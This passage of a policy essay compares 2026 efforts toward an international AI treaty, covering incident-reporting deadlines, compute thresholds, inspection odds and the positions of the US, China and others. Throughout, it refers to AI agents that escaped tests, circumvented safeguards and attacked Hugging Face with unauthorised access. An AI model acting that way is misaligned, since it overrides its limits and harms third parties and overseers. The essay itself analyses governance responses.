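| Standing secretariat | None | Planned in Shanghai | Council of Europe staff | None |
| Willingness to revise | Open to more countries; the institution is still to be designed | Untested | Through the Conference of the Parties, once in force | More meetings are possible, but there is little text to revise |
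| Triggering event | AI systems' escapes from tests, and warnings from the industry | None; China proposed it in 2025 | None; work began in 2019 | Possibly the same incidents |
| Means of verification | Requested but not designed | None among its stated aims | Review by the parties, without inspections | None announced |

By the time MARPOL succeeded, it had a detailed text, a secretariat and American backing, and it followed a series of accidents. None of the four AI initiatives has all of these advantages. The convention has the best text, but its duties mostly address a different problem. The talks involve the two governments whose agreement matters most, but there is no draft.

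These strengths could be combined. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, where other countries then negotiated changes. The United States and China could similarly agree on a rule and then take it to the UN. That is perhaps the most plausible route to an AI treaty that affects frontier developers, although neither government has said it wants one.

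### Did the Hugging Face attack work as a trigger?

The July attack probably helped produce the Finnish-Norwegian declaration. The leaders refer to AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did. But the description also fits incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and The Straits Times lists other events from September, including a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

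The timing suggests that the warnings prompted the declaration at least as much as the attack did. The declaration came ten weeks after the attack but only 13 days after the researcher spoke out. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people in AI companies, according to Anews. The attack made those concerns harder to dismiss, but heads of government seem to have needed insiders to interpret it before they acted.

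The attack did not prompt the Chinese-led organisation, because China had proposed it in 2025 and the first 29 members signed on 16 July, before OpenAI had found that its own agents were responsible. The attack is more likely to have led to the US-China incident channel, though Trump and Xi had other reasons to talk about AI. In the US, the White House responded with the voluntary Joint Commitment. A declaration, a channel and a set of company promises followed the attack, but none of them created a binding duty between states.

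After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties within five months. The AI incident in July, when an American company's agents attacked another company based in the United States, is not quite comparable. Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout across borders, whereas no foreign government could complain of an injury from the July attack as Sweden could in 1986. The IAEA also had its guidelines ready, and nobody had prepared an equivalent for AI incidents.

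The attack shows that such a text would have to specify when the notice period starts, because the developer of an AI agent, unlike a Soviet reactor operator who knew whose reactor had exploded, may not know what the agent has done. Suppose a treaty had required notice within 72 hours, the limit in New York's law. By OpenAI's account, the attack ended on 13 July and the company traced it to its agents on 20 July. If the period started with the attack, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If it started with the discovery, other governments could have waited until 23 July for notice, ten days after the attack ended.

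A sensible drafter might therefore also require the victim to report the incident and governments to help trace its source. Such details are hard to work out in the weeks after a disaster. Preparing them now would be worthwhile even for people who think the July attack was too small to produce a treaty, because a more serious incident could suddenly create demand for one.

### Thresholds and inspections

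Researchers have asked for far more than incident reports. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted limits on AI in place by the end of 2026. Semafor's *world leaders demand consensus on ai safety in open letter* reports that they proposed building these limits on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. They were deliberately treating voluntary texts as markers. Of the four texts and processes, only the US-China talks have come close to such a limit, through the spoken understanding on military decisions.

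A treaty on frontier models would also need a threshold for which models it covers, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An advanced AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the lowest of these thresholds in 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds, but would take 10,000 times as long to reach the highest.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days | What inspectors would have to watch |
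|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 | Individual chips |
| 10²³ | 100 | Small server rooms |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Large data centres |
| 10²⁶ (California's law) | 100,000 | The very largest data centres |

A lower threshold would catch more models, but it might also produce a treaty that nobody could enforce. With the highest thresholds, inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, while the lowest would require them to track individual chips through shops, universities and private offices.

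Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Finnish-Norwegian leaders wrote instead about capability thresholds, which are more closely tied to danger. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and the tests are still unreliable. Drafters could combine the two by using computing power to determine which models developers must test, then basing the next steps on the results.

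The effectiveness of inspections also depends on how many sites are visited. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months at one declared data centre, and inspectors visit a random tenth of all declared sites each month. Their chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they visit 30% of sites a month, the chance rises to 76%. These figures assume that a visit always reveals the run, which would require access to the chips' records.

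Visits to declared sites would not find a secret one, so the treaty would also need a register of who owns advanced chips. American export controls already involve some of this tracking. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026, and they now cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. The same kind of records could support a treaty, but China is unlikely to trust a register that grew out of rules designed to restrict its industry.

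### Who wants a central body, and who refuses

The governments that signed the September declaration argue that AI's risks cross borders and that effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation, as Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They could restrict what foreign companies sell to them, but a dangerous model can harm a country where it isn't sold, so they have a strong interest in rules that apply where it is built.

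Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. He told reporters in September that the United States led China by at least a year and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". Without reliable inspections, a treaty could leave the United States limiting its AI development while China continued, the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma. A country that is ahead also has more to lose from inspectors, who might take commercial or military secrets back to their own countries.

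Bessent's version of the argument is weaker. He said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that frontier American laboratories were the best defence (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Staying ahead of China may help against Chinese attacks, but it doesn't protect anyone from an American developer's mistakes.

The American refusal is also less complete than it sounds. Frudd quotes Trump saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The objection to slowing down doesn't apply to a duty to report incidents, since reporting takes little time away from training. Opinion in Washington is divided. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

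China presents its organisation as a service to poorer countries. Its 2025 plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI an international public good. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi said in July that the new organisation answers a call from the Global South. This appeal has substance because a government with few chips and specialists may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about limiting models it could never build. The Finnish-Norwegian group seems to recognise this, since it wants stronger oversight without a wider gap in access.

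Sceptics can answer that access and safety limits are different things, and that a host country with a large AI industry will have considerable influence over an organisation's agenda. China would also gain political support against American chip controls. The organisation could still be useful for safety, but these objections mean that China's stated wish for AI to remain under human control needs a more specific test, such as whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

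Some critics, such as Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, consider a treaty the wrong priority. He says that talks would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would instead enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that most treaties are slow, and enforcement could begin immediately. But one government's courts have limited reach over developers abroad. The two approaches conflict only if ministers use the prospect of a treaty as an excuse not to enforce existing law.

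### Do rival texts help or divide?

The Finnish-Norwegian declaration had 20 countries at its launch, and the Chinese-led organisation has 38 founding members. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so together they cover at most 57 countries, less than a third of the UN's membership. If the two texts competed, each would weaken the other as a focal point, and governments that wanted to avoid strict rules could join whichever was milder.

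The declaration and the organisation don't really compete at present, because the declaration makes requests without creating an institution and the organisation has no safety duties. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the declaration and said the organisation could become a leading international institution, KBC reports. Guterres has welcomed both. A country that wants testing standards from one group and computing resources from the other has no reason to choose between them yet.

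The choice would matter in practice if both groups wrote standards for testing frontier models. A developer could then cite whichever standard was easier to meet, and each side could dismiss the other's tests as political. Shaffer and Pollack found this pattern where powerful states disagreed about who would gain. Rival UN bodies on cyberspace reaffirmed the same norms, so a shared text can survive such a split, but no treaty on state conduct followed.

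The US-China talks could weaken both groups in another way. If the two powers can manage the risks they pose to each other by telephone, they have less reason to accept inspections that protect everybody else. They might instead agree to the rule that smaller countries can't obtain on their own. That would resemble the start of Abbott and Snidal's small-group pathway, although this group would have only two members, and they are rivals.

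Incident reporting is the only specific duty these efforts already share. The Finnish-Norwegian group asks governments to share reports, the United States and China have agreed on a channel, and California and New York have written deadlines into law. Reporting places little burden on a leading country and requires no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. If a binding agreement on frontier AI comes out of the 2026 texts, it will more likely start with notification than with limits on training. Other governments would have learned of the July attack under such a duty, but it would not have stopped the agents.
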